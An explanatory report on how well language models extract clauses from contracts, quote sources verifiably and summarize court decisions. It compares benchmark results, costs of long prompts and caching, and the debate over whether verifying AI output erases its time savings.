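Liu and colleagues define the last figure as a share of "test cases", but it must be a share of the pairs that have a clause. Only 30% of all pairs have one, so if the 30.6% rate were a share of all pairs, the compressed Qwen3 model would have missed every clause and its F1 would be zero.

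A low rate of wrong "no clause" answers can be misleading. Gemma 3 4B never gave a wrong "no clause" answer, yet it had the lowest F1 in the table because it returned a passage for about 85% of the questions that had no answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for about half of them and GPT-4.1 for about a fifth. A lawyer using Gemini would rarely get a wrong "no clause" answer but would have many irrelevant passages to discard.

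The models also missed more clauses by quoting the wrong text, or too little of it, than by wrongly answering "no clause". GPT-4.1 failed on about 31% of the pairs that had a clause. It answered "no clause" on 7% of these pairs, and in the other failures it quoted text that did not cover the whole passage the experts had marked. Some of these quotations would probably still have led a lawyer to the right place, since the scoring rule gave no credit for a quotation that left out a few words.

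Accuracy depended heavily on the type of clause. GPT-4.1 mini scored an F1 of about .9 for governing law and the parties' names, but close to zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. The last three are rarer and can be costly to miss. Letting an open model reason at length before answering usually made its quotations closer to the experts' but lowered its F1, which fell from .473 to .387 for Qwen3 14B.

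A mid-2025 model could therefore miss the right clause even when the prompt contained every clause. Liu and colleagues did not test the same models on selected passages, so it is unclear from their scores whether selecting passages would have worked better or worse.

### Results from 2026

Newer models have scored higher when given whole contracts, though on an easier test. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 24 contracts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens from US securities filings. The researchers asked each model for 26 items in a single prompt, including dates, contract values and termination clauses. At least two lawyers had reviewed each contract, which gave 508 labeled answers in total. The researchers work for Onit, which developed one of the models, Olava Extract, and trained it for this task.

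| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | .812 | .874 | .842 | $0.018 to $0.147 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | .783 | .860 | .820 | $0.187 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .777 | .862 | .817 | $0.258 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .745 | .855 | .796 | $0.456 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .693 | .898 | .783 | $0.149 |
| GPT-5.4 | .686 | .902 | .779 | $0.262 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored .783 here, while its preview version scored .497 in *ContractEval*. Most of that difference must come from how the two studies tested the models. Lincoln and colleagues used only contracts in which a first extraction pass had found at least 22 of the 26 items, so the models had few chances to invent a clause that the contract lacked. For long clauses, they also gave credit for overlap with the lawyers' passage instead of requiring full coverage. With 24 contracts and no significance tests,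 the order of the top three models could easily be due to chance.

On individual items, every model scored at least .97 for the parties and .92 for governing law, but none exceeded .48 for the annual contract value. Models may have to work out that value from several provisions, so having the whole contract should help, but evidently it is not enough. The scoring method also lowered these scores, because an amount could be marked wrong if its format differed from the lawyers' answer.

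Hany and colleagues made the most direct comparison for sets of related documents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on six agreements totaling about 163,000 tokens, using 18 questions that the documents could answer. The model answered each question once from the full set and once from ten selected passages, and a second model compared both answers with a reference answer. The second model rated them equally good on 16 questions and rated the answer from the full set higher on the other two. Both of those questions depended on several cross-referenced clauses, where access to whole documents would be expected to help.

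When the selector could also follow cross-references through an index, all 18 comparisons were ties. But two answers could tie because both were wrong, and the lawyer who reviewed the questions considered only a handful of them hard. The full set may have a larger advantage on difficult questions, but this test was unlikely to detect it.

Companies that supply software to law firms have begun to run even larger jobs. *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Lawyer, 2026) reports a claim by one of them, Legora, that its agent used GPT-6 Astra to check the figures in a set of draft accounts against their supporting schedules, covering 41 documents in a single run that took minutes. Legora is describing its own product, and the agent may have opened the documents one after another instead of placing them all in one prompt.

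### Reading every chunk and merging the answers

A model with a small context window can still read a whole contract in pieces. Unlike selection, this method discards nothing before the model has seen it:

1. A program cuts the contract into chunks, usually with some overlap.
2. It sends every chunk to the model with the same question and allows the answer "Does not exist".
3. It collects the answers, along with the position of the chunk that each came from.
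4. It merges them into one answer for the contract.

The fourth step is the difficult one. Suppose a lawyer asks how either party can end a supply contract early. Two overlapping chunks both yield "90 days' notice". A third yields "30 days' notice if Supplier raises its prices", and a fourth yields a sentence about returning materials after termination. The program has to merge the first two answers, keep the third as an additional right, and reject the fourth. A majority vote would drop the 30-day right. If the third answer came from an amendment that replaced the 90-day rule, only the third answer would be correct, but the program might not be able to tell this from the answers alone.

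Absent clauses cause another problem, because each chunk gives the model a new chance to find something that is not there. If it wrongly returned a passage from 5% of chunks, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false answer in a contract of 15 chunks would be

1 − .95¹⁵ ≈ .54

The merging step must therefore be able to reject a lone answer, even though a genuine clause also usually produces only one.

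Merging also cannot fix an answer that depended on text in two distant chunks. If chunk 2 defines a term and chunk 11 contains the clause that uses it, no single prompt contains both. Reading every chunk avoids the selector's omissions but loses the main advantage of having the whole contract in one prompt.

### The Qwen-2 experiment

Klem and Al (2025), in *LLMs for LLMs*, applied this method to CUAD with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2, an open model from Alibaba. This version runs on an ordinary computer. They found that a chunk size of 1,000 worked best. For each pair of neighboring chunks, they added an overlapping chunk made from the second half of one and the first half of the next. At 1,000 words per chunk, an average CUAD contract would make 8 chunks plus 7 overlapping ones, so asking all 41 questions would take 615 prompts.

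Klem and Al used two rules to choose among the candidate answers. One scores a candidate higher if it comes from a part of the contract where answers to that question are common. To find those parts, they divided each contract with known answers into 100 equal segments and recorded where the answer to each question appeared. This rule assumes that long contracts arrange their clauses in roughly the same relative order as short ones.

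Under the other rule, a program groups similar answers by their embeddings and gives less weight to answers from large groups, the opposite of a vote. Klem and Al had noticed that most chunks produced wrong answers that resembled each other, while the right answer tended to stand alone. But a contract that repeats a provision would produce a group of correct answers, and overlapping chunks can also duplicate a correct answer, so this rule may penalize the right one.

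The results suggest that the interaction mattered. Klem and Al tried a basic prompt and a more detailed one, which told the model it had an excerpt, restated the question and asked for a word-for-word quotation. The table shows the share of correct answers across all of CUAD, as scored automatically.

| Prompt | Without overlapping chunks | With overlapping chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 32.4% | 26.8% |
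| Detailed | 36.1% | 51.9% |

Overlap made the results worse with the basic prompt. Klem and Al suspect the model phrased right and wrong answers so similarly that the program grouped them together and marked both down.

To compare Qwen-2 with DeBERTa, the best fine-tuned model in the original CUAD study, people judged the answers for the 102 test contracts. Qwen-2 gave 250 more correct answers, an average gain of about 9% per question. When Klem and Al excluded correct reports that no clause existed, the lead shrank to 34 answers, or about 6% per question. Most of the improvement therefore came from recognizing that a clause was absent. This is useful to a lawyer, but it is weaker evidence that the method finds clauses a fine-tuned model would miss.

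The experiment shows that a small general model with no training on the task can match a specialized one from 2021. It reveals less about the method, because some of the errors came from the model's limitations. Qwen-2 sometimes summarized the excerpt instead of answering, and when asked for the name of a document it could reply "Document Name". Klem and Al expected larger models to do better but did not test any. They also did not compare reading in chunks with putting the whole contract in one prompt.

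### What length costs and how caching helps

The cost of the input is proportional to its length. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* lists the same price per token for a 900,000-token prompt as for a 9,000-token one, so the longer prompt costs 100 times as much. *ContractEval* sent each contract to the model about 40 times, in separate prompts, and Liu and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-4.1 on the full test at about $50.

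Caching reduces the cost of this repetition. The provider processes the text at the start of a prompt, stores the result, and reuses it when a later prompt begins with the same text. The contract therefore has to come before the question. According to its *Flagship models* price list, OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, $10 per million to store text for 30 minutes, and $0.40 per million to reuse it.

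The table applies these prices to the 39,600-token supply contract from the earlier example, with eight questions asked in separate prompts. It leaves out the instructions and answers, which cost about the same in each case.

| Text in each prompt | First question | Each later question | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole contract, not cached | $0.317 | $0.317 | $2.53 |
| Whole contract, cached | $0.396 | $0.016 | $0.51 |
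| 90 selected sentences | $0.024 | $0.024 | $0.19 |

Caching cuts the cost of giving the model the whole contract by four fifths. Selection is still cheaper for eight questions, but each further question costs less with the cached contract, and the two methods cost the same at 48 questions. For the 41 questions in CUAD, the cached contract would cost $1.03 and selection $0.97. Either amount is trivial for one contract compared with the price of a lawyer's time, but it adds up for a company with tens of thousands of contracts.

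Hany and colleagues derived a general rule for the cost of each question once the text is in the cache. Sending the whole text is cheaper when

length of whole text < length of selected text × (input price / cached price)

They used prices of $3 and $0.30 per million tokens, a ratio of 10. Their selector sent about 9,400 tokens per question, so sending the whole text was cheaper only below about 94,000 tokens, and their six documents exceeded that. The ratio is now 20 for GPT-6.2 Astra and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, 40 for that model. This raises the break-even lengths to 188,000 and 376,000 tokens, so the same six documents would now be cheaper to send whole.

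This saving depends on asking the questions close together. Hany and colleagues used a cache that expired after five minutes, so a lawyer who asks three questions today and two tomorrow would pay to store the documents twice. OpenAI also offers 12-hour storage at twice the price of 30-minute storage.

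## Fixed answers and quotations that can be checked

Some companies that build contract-review tools argue that the tools should give fixed answers instead of free prose. *Questions about Contracts* (Roegiest, Chitta and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for Zuva, a company in Toronto, using the example of a landlord who has a large collection of leases and must comply with a new environmental law. The landlord's lawyer first wants the leases with no environmental indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses from contamination. Next come the leases in which the tenant indemnifies the landlord, then those in which the landlord indemnifies the tenant, and then those in which each indemnifies the other. A program can sort the whole collection if the tool gives one of these four answers for every lease, but if it writes a paragraph about each, the lawyer has to read them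 all.

Prose answers also vary between runs. Roegiest and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo several times who indemnifies whom in a single indemnity clause. The wording changed even though they set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0. Two of the three answers they print are short statements that each party indemnifies the other. The third adds that the lessor does not cover contamination caused by the lessee's gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which the lessee covers instead. The answers are consistent on who indemnifies whom, but a program that compares text would treat them as three different results. The longest answer is the most useful to a lawyer, and a fixed answer of "both" would omit its detail.

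### Choosing from a list

Roegiest and colleagues' prompts supply the clause, the question and a list of possible answers. They also tell the model to:

- act as a party to the agreement,
- rely only on what it has read in the prompt,
- reply "Unable to determine" if the clause does not settle the question,
- choose the most correct option, or options where several can apply, and give no justification.

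The team tested four models on clauses that annotators had extracted from US and Canadian filings. A lawyer supplied the correct answers. The table shows accuracy in percent. Where there were two sets of answer options, it gives the results for the shorter set.

| Question | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a geographical restriction on solicitation? | 96.5 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
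| Who indemnifies whom? | 66.1 | 94.2 | 79.3 | 47.9 |
| Can the agreement be terminated for convenience? | 96.0 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 30.2 |

The solicitation scores are less impressive than they look because 185 of the 200 clauses had the same right answer, so a program that always gave it would score 92.5%. GPT-4 scored barely higher than that, and PaLM 2 and Llama 2 scored lower. GPT-3.5-Turbo made about seven errors, so it must have recognized at least eight of the 15 clauses with a different answer. A lawyer would probably be looking for those 15, but there is no separate score for them.

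The termination question, about ending a contract without giving a reason, allowed several answers. Roegiest and colleagues counted a response as correct if it included at least one right option, so a model that selected every option would have scored 100%. Only the indemnity scores are free of both problems. On the indemnity question, GPT-3.5-Turbo was wrong on a third of the clauses, even though the team had tuned the prompts for it.

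The wording of the options also affected accuracy. When full sentences replaced "yes" and "no" on the solicitation question, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 59.8% because it answered "Unable to determine" for many clauses. In practice that answer would send the clause to a lawyer, which is usually less harmful than a wrong answer, but both answers count as errors in the accuracy score.

Roegiest and colleagues also tried a cheaper method without a generative model. It embedded the clause and each answer option, then picked the option closest to the clause. With full-sentence options, a version of LegalBERT scored 91.9% on the solicitation question but recognized none of the 15 unusual clauses. On the indemnity question it scored only 32.2%, and OpenAI's Ada embeddings did worse. Embeddings may have failed to separate the indemnity options because options that reverse who indemnifies whom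 use nearly the same words.

Writing a prompt for every question takes skill that most lawyers don't want to learn, so Roegiest and colleagues built general templates in which the user fills in only the clause name and the possible answers. The question becomes "Which of the following is true according to the clause you have read?" For GPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy hardly changed on indemnity (67.8% to 67.7%) or termination (96.0% to 95.1%), but on solicitation it fell from 93.9% to 77.4%, well below the score for always giving the most common answer. They conclude that templates reduce accuracy only slightly, but for this model that is true of only two of their three questions.

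A fourth question, how long a non-solicitation clause lasts, could not be answered from a fixed list, so the models had to return a short text. With its best prompt, GPT-4 produced exactly the expected words for only 21.6% of clauses, but people who read the answers found the right information in 86.9%. Many correct answers were therefore in a form that a program could not recognize. Other answers were wrong, as when PaLM 2 gave a period of two years for a clause that lasted 90 days.

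The models did not always keep to the required form, either. Llama 2 often began with "Based on the clause you provided", which a program then had to remove. Newer systems can enforce the form in software. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) requires two fields, an explanation followed by a label that must be "Contradiction", "Entailment" or "NotMentioned". The model therefore normally gives its reasons before it chooses a label, whereas Zuva banned justifications.

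### Long clauses and repeated requests

Zuva's templates worked poorly on long clauses that contain a lot of text besides the answer. Roegiest and Chitta (2024), in *Answering Questions in Stages*, tested a remedy on about 200 clauses. The model first summarizes the clause, given the question and answer options, and then chooses from the options using only the summary. This is a small select-then-generate pipeline within a single clause. An answer counted as correct only if it included all the right options and no wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

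| Clause | GPT-4o, one prompt | GPT-4o, two prompts | GPT-4 Turbo, one prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of control | 47 | 57 | 55 | 66 |
| Insurance | 51 | 58 | 51 | 54 |
| Assignment | 84 | 83 | 81 | 80 |
| Force majeure | 68 | 68 | 73 | 73 |

The extra step helped on the two hardest clauses and made almost no difference to the others. Even with it, GPT-4o gave a fully correct answer on change of control only 57% of the time.

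One contract, between the chip company AMD and a manufacturer, shows why. If control of a third company changes, AMD may no longer use that company as a second manufacturer for some products. The expected answer was that a change of control triggers an obligation other than notice or consent. Given a single detailed prompt, GPT-4o answered that a party may not undergo a change of control at all. When it first wrote a summary without seeing the answer options, it chose the right answer but also answered that the agreement remains in effect regardless. It was fully correct only when it had the options while summarizing. Roegiest and Chitta report that they had debated among themselves whether the extra answer was wrong. A fixed list of answers still requires legal judgment, but whoever writes the options exercises much of it. A lawyer who sees only "other obligation" also won't know that AMD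 could lose a second manufacturer.

Fixed answers make it easy to measure how stable a model's answers are. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on ContractNLI, in which a model labels statements about a non-disclosure agreement as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned. They took 30 agreements, chose one statement for each, and requested its label 12 times, varying the form of the request. For example, some requests presented the statement alone, while others included the 16 other statements for that agreement.

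| Model | Right all 12 times | Wrong in the same way all 12 times | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 | 6 | 2 |

Zuva's complaint about inconsistent prose was fair, but a consistent answer may still be wrong. GPT-6 Astra was the more consistent of the two systems, but it repeated the same wrong label on six of the 30 statements, so a lawyer could not have caught those errors by asking again. In a follow-up with four systems and 93 more agreements, answers that never changed were right between 80% and 92% of the time.

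### How a program checks a quotation

A label can be compared across contracts, but it gives a lawyer nothing to verify. For that, the tool has to return the words it relied on, as Liu and colleagues required in *ContractEval*. A system can then check the output in three steps:

1. A program searches the source for the quoted words.
2. If it finds them, it records their position and gives the reader a link to it.
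3. A person or a second model judges whether the passage supports the answer.

The search needs no language model, so it takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It needs a rule for what counts as a match. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which concerns fact-checking in general, describes a program that accepts a quotation only if it is one unbroken stretch of the source, at least two words and eight characters long. The program standardizes spacing, dashes and quotation marks before it looks for a match. It drops any quotation that fails, and no model can overrule that decision.

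That rule rejects some legitimate quotations. For *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) used Nemotron 3 Ultra, an Nvidia model, to help build a collection of questions and answers about Canadian statutes. They found that the model often joined the opening words of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between, as lawyers also do when they quote statutes. Their program therefore also accepted quotations made of separate fragments, as long as every fragment occurred in the statute.

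The looser rule can accept misleading quotations from contracts. Suppose a clause reads "Supplier may not assign this Agreement, except to a purchaser of its business, without Customer's consent." A model could drop the exception and quote it as "Supplier may not assign this Agreement without Customer's consent." The strict rule would reject this quotation, but the looser rule would accept it because both fragments appear in the clause.

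Checking a citation to a court decision has to begin with whether the case exists. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) puts this step before searching for the quoted words and testing whether the decision supports the point. If the case does not exist, everything attributed to it fails too.

### A genuine quotation and a wrong answer

Even the strict rule cannot help when the exception is in another part of the contract. Suppose a company plans to buy a supplier's business and wants to know whether it needs the customer's consent to take over a contract. The contract contains these two provisions:

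- Section 14.2: "Supplier may not assign this Agreement without Customer's written consent."
- Section 19.6: "Section 14.2 does not apply to an assignment to a purchaser of Supplier's business."

The tool answers that the buyer needs consent, and quotes section 14.2 in full.

| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the quoted words in the contract? | Yes, word for word | Pass |
| Does the link lead to them? | Yes, to section 14.2 | Pass |
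| Does the quotation support the answer? | Yes, when read alone | Pass |
| Does another provision change the answer? | Yes, section 19.6 | Fail |

A system that stops after the third check would approve a wrong answer. The buyer might then ask for consent it does not need, and the customer could use the request to renegotiate the price. A program could find the exception here by searching the contract for other mentions of "14.2", but that search would fail if section 19.6 began "Notwithstanding anything in this Agreement" and gave no section number. If the tool had selected passages first and missed section 19.6, a second model given only those passages could not find the exception either.

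*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* addresses the problem by having a second model confirm that it has checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. This makes the check explicit, but the confirmation is only as reliable as the second model. The problem could affect much of contract review. *LegalHalluLens* identifies lost conditions and "modal drift", such as turning "may" into "must", as the main difficulty in checking 27 of CUAD's 41 clause types.

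A genuine passage from a court decision can also be a litigant's argument rather than the court's view. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports on Chinese law, describes a report that cited a real case about property between spouses. According to the report, the court had treated one term of an agreement as a gift contract. The judgment does contain that view, but as a litigant's argument that the court rejected. A search for the words would have found them without revealing the error.

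### Whether the quotation supports the answer

Leading models now copy quotations accurately, but the quotations often support only part of a statement. The best evidence comes from a medical study, *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which asked 14 models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and required a word-for-word quotation for every claim.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported |
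|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Most of the shortfall came from added details. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted did not mention when to start. The missing evidence was usually in the text the model had read. When another model searched that text for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. This suggests that Claude Opus 5 often chose too short a quotation for a claim it had grounds to make. However, the model that judged support saw only the question, the claim and the quotation, so it would have approved the answer about section 14.2.

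A second model also can't always tell whether a source supports a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this with real citations from US court opinions and briefs, whose writers have a professional duty to verify what they cite. Verma changed either the case or only the page number, then gave each model the cited text and asked whether it supported the point. The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

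In one example, the point was that courts must read statements in context, but the substituted page was about casino competition in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page and supplied a supporting sentence that was not on it. A plain text search would have caught many such errors, because when GPT-5 wrongly accepted a page for a point that included a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time.

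When Verma gave the models stricter instructions to check the page for the quoted words and for support of the specific point, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 55.5%, but it also rejected 16.9% of sound citations, up from 11.6%. The true detection rates may be somewhat higher, because some of the substituted pages probably did support the point. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time.

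Some systems run such checks automatically before the user sees an answer. *CiteGuard-RAG* (Barua, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each sentence of a draft. If a sentence fails, the system rewrites the answer once, and if the rewrite also fails, it declines to answer. On the team's own questions about housing law, 98.3% of answers were correct and grounded in the sources, compared with 8.7% with the checks turned off.

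The result did not hold for contracts. On 50 questions from CUAD, every citation pointed to a passage the system had retrieved, but only 54% of answers were correct. The system also declined to answer 56% of the questions that had an answer. Its test of whether a cited passage supported a sentence was also weak, because a sentence passed if it shared a tenth of its words with the passage or if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was at least .40. For example, "Supplier may assign this Agreement" would pass against a clause stating that Supplier may not.

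### Court summaries that lead back to the source

Quotations can also make a summary easier to check. *Legal Summarisation through LLMs* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2023) describes PRODIGIT, a project of Italy's tax-court council and finance ministry. Its summaries are meant to help judges and lawyers decide which tax decisions to read in full. The team worked with about 1,500 decisions on registration tax, a tax on recording contracts and other documents.

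The team first tried summaries made only of copied sentences. Older programs such as LexRank, which picks the sentences most similar to the rest of a text, produced long extracts with gaps. The team then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to select the five most important sentences and list them in their original order, but the models often joined fragments of different sentences instead. The results were shorter and more informative, but a reader could no longer assume that each sentence came from the court. The text search is still necessary because models may not copy exactly even when told to.

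The team came to prefer a design that combines rewriting with quotation. For each legal issue in a decision, GPT-4 writes a general question and the principle that answers it. In an extended version of the prompt, the team also requests keywords and up to three "base texts", which are passages copied without change. One decision concerned tax relief for first-time home buyers, where a buyer already owned a property with 17.9 square meters of living space. The court held that owning an unsuitable home does not rule out the relief. GPT-4 stated the principle and gave three base texts. Two of them are parts of one sentence, and the first part supports nothing by itself because it only names the tax provisions.

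Experts in tax law rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without being told which system had written them. Twelve took part in the first round and about 80 in the second, which produced around 50 ratings for each system.

| Summary | Round | Completeness | Correctness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexRank, copied sentences | 1 | 3.15 | 3.69 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4, copied sentences | 1 | 3.00 | 3.60 | 2.80 |
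| GPT-4, continuous prose | 1 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4, issue by issue | 1 | 3.75 | 3.62 | 3.38 |
| GPT-4, continuous prose | 2 | 3.20 | 3.54 | 3.30 |
| GPT-4, issue by issue | 2 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.54 |

In the first round, the experts preferred GPT-4's prose to the copied sentences, even on correctness. They may have marked extracts down for misleading gaps. In the second round, the issue-by-issue format scored higher. Its lead in completeness is fairly convincing, but individual ratings varied so widely that its small lead in correctness could be due to chance. On the advice of the project's ethics committee, the team did not include human-written summaries, so the ratings do not measure how close GPT-4 came to a lawyer's work. The team also did not count how many base texts matched the decision exactly.

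A Romanian system gives people a chance to correct the output at each stage. Court decisions in Romania must open with a summary of the case file, which can run to several long documents. Bădoiu, Gutu-Robu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Language Models for Document Summarization in the Romanian Judicial System*, built their tool on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that a court can run on its own computers. It works in four steps:

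1. Versions of the model trained for this task mark which words in each document name the parties or set out the claims, legal grounds, arguments and evidence.
2. A user checks the highlighted text and corrects it.
3. Other versions of the model summarize the arguments and put the remaining items into a standard form.
4. The user checks these pieces, and a program assembles them into the summary.

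The first step cannot invent text, because the model only labels words that are already there, but it can leave text out. On 400 test samples, recall for the legal arguments was 84%, so the model missed about a sixth of what annotators had marked. Highlighting makes it easy to spot text that was wrongly included, but not arguments that were missed.

An earlier version of the system wrote several complete summaries and checked the names and legal articles in them against the source. If a summary contained one to five that were not in the source, the program deleted the sentences containing them. If it contained more, the program discarded the summary. The system also linked each summary paragraph to source paragraphs with a cosine similarity of at least .5. The name check can catch an invented name but not real names in the wrong roles, and the summaries sometimes confused the plaintiff with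 the defendant.

Bădoiu and colleagues used ROUGE and BERTScore to compare both versions with human-written summaries of 100 cases. BERTScore compares the embeddings of words, so words with similar meanings raise the score.

| System | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without extra training | .264 | .641 | not given |
| Complete summaries with name check | .390 | .820 | 4 minutes |
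| Step-by-step system | .628 | .904 | 2 minutes |

The step-by-step system was clearly better, and several Romanian courts now use it. Bădoiu and colleagues describe its summaries as human-level and factually accurate. However, its BERTScore of .904 does not mean that 90% of the statements are right, and the researchers did not count unsupported statements separately.

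## The objection that checking takes back the time saved

The Romanian tool stops twice in every case so that a user can check its work, and most of the other designs described so far also leave some checking to a person. Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that each gain in efficiency from AI brings a matching duty to check the output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible.

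### Yuvaraj's argument

Yuvaraj begins with two flaws that he considers structural. AI models do not understand whether their output is true, and users cannot know how the models reach an answer. The second flaw makes the first more serious, because a lawyer who cannot rely on a tool to get the facts right needs to see how it reached its answer. In a shorter article for general readers, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he cites a study in which tools made for law firms produced false information between 17% and 33% of the time. Those tools were answering legal research questions, not summarizing documents supplied by the user.

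Yuvaraj's other premise is that lawyers owe duties of honesty and integrity and must not mislead the court, so they have to stand by the accuracy of everything they produce. He concludes that they must "exhaustively verify" whatever an AI model writes for them.

The legal website Xira quotes the paper's measure of value, which is a simple subtraction:

net value = efficiency gain − verification cost

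Using AI saves time, salaries and other resources, but the output has to be checked by hand. Yuvaraj hypothesizes that the burden of checking grows with the savings, because the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important checking becomes. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj's paper also rejects automated checking as a solution, since the checking system may have the same two flaws.

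The hypothesis is based on the importance of checking, but that does not determine how long checking takes. Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to read and summarize a judgment, a tool writes the summary in five minutes, and checking the summary against the judgment takes two hours. The lawyer saves 55 minutes. A newer tool that finishes in one minute saves four more minutes, because checking still takes two hours. Checking therefore limits the saving to an hour however fast the tool becomes, but it does not cancel the time saved by a faster tool.

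Yuvaraj doesn't measure how long checking takes. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a rebuttal in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, criticizes the paper for this. It also argues that checking is nothing new, because lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and partners' drafts. This is a fair point about the formula. If the alternative to AI is a junior lawyer's summary, someone has to check the work either way, so checking counts against the model only if its version takes longer to check. But the rebuttal has no timings either, and the "60% quality" first draft that it says saves meaningful time is only an illustration.

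A reader who replied below the rebuttal pointed out that it can take a long time to confirm that an invented case does not exist, and that lawyers using textbooks never have to do this. Lawyers can largely avoid this search by supplying the document themselves and asking only about its contents.

Errors remain even when a tool answers from supplied documents. In a test described in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced public defenders sent 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user provides. It had a small set of relevant briefs, but 66% of its answers had problems. Some invented citations or referred to the briefs incorrectly, and others missed legal nuance. The 66% also includes answers that were only wordy or incomplete, so the share with false statements was probably lower.

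### Adams's objection to summarizing contracts

Ken Adams, who writes about contract drafting, makes the narrower objection that nobody should summarize contracts, with or without AI. In LegalSifter's *Something Else to Not Use AI For* (2024), he gives two reasons. A summary leaves out whatever matters less, but in a contract, he writes, "everything matters". Summarizing also changes the words, and different words can have a different legal effect. LegalSifter, which publishes his blog, sells contract software, so Adams has a commercial connection to the market he criticizes.

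Adams had two versions of ChatGPT summarize one long sentence in which a consultant makes a series of promises and statements to a company called AssetMark. The table shows some of the changes in wording. Adams pointed out the first three. The last comes from the older version's summary, which he thought was clearly worse and did not analyze.

| Contract | Summary | Version | Effect of the change |
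|---|---|---|---|
| Deliverables "will materially conform" to the specifications | They "will meet the agreed-upon requirements" | ChatGPT 4 | Minor defects now seem to break the promise |
| No "pending or threatened litigation" that would seriously affect performance | No "legal issues" | ChatGPT 4 | The statement seems to cover more than lawsuits |
| "Services", "Deliverables" and "Indemnified Items" | "work" | ChatGPT 4 | Three defined terms become one |
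| No infringement "to the best of" the consultant's knowledge | The consultant "guarantees" there is none | ChatGPT 3.5 | The consultant seems liable even for infringement it did not know about |

When Adams gave ChatGPT the whole contract, the summary had so little detail that he considered it useless, though he assumed he could have asked for more.

Adams recommends an outline instead. It describes the contract's structure, points out the main issues, and refers the reader to the contract for the rest. An entry can be as simple as "Governing Law: Pennsylvania", which is what an extraction tool returns. He doubted that ChatGPT could prepare an outline, because each one has to suit a particular need. The 2026 results of Lincoln and colleagues show that this doubt is out of date for simple entries such as governing law, but it is still partly justified for harder ones, such as the annual contract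 value.

Adams's own outline shows how hard his standard is to meet. He faults ChatGPT for leaving out a reference to section 3(c), but his outline leaves it out too. The contract requires the consultant to use industry best practices to keep out harmful code, while the outline has "must protect against harmful code", which sounds stricter. The outline is safer mainly because each entry gives a clause number and the reader knows to look it up. A summary that linked every statement to its source would offer much the same protection if the reader followed the links. Adams's objection is therefore strongest against summaries that people read in place of the contract.

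### When a check is quick or an error is cheap

The time needed for checking depends on how much a lawyer has to read. The 39,600-token supply contract in the earlier example has about 29,700 words, which take about two hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the tool gives eight answers and links each to the 11 sentences behind it, the linked text totals about 2,200 words, which take about nine minutes. A lawyer who can rely on the links therefore saves most of the two hours. Yuvaraj's argument is most convincing when the lawyer has to reread the contract, because the tool then saves little time.

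It also matters what an error would cost. In purely financial terms, a check that would catch any error is worth making when

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. Two hours of rereading the contract costs $600, which is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than $12,000. A one-minute look at a linked passage costs $5 and is worthwhile if an error would cost more than $100. A lawyer sorting old leases to decide which to read first may lose only a few minutes to a mistake, but a mistake in advising the buyer of a company could cost the client millions.

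Law Journal Newsletters (2026) makes a similar distinction between low-stakes tasks, where checking takes little effort, and core legal work, where it takes much more. Yuvaraj's reasoning allows for this because he ties the need for checking to the harm mistakes can do, and he accepts that the technology can be useful in some contexts. But a lawyer's duties do not depend only on weighing harm against effort, and no court would accept low stakes as an excuse for failing to check a false statement.

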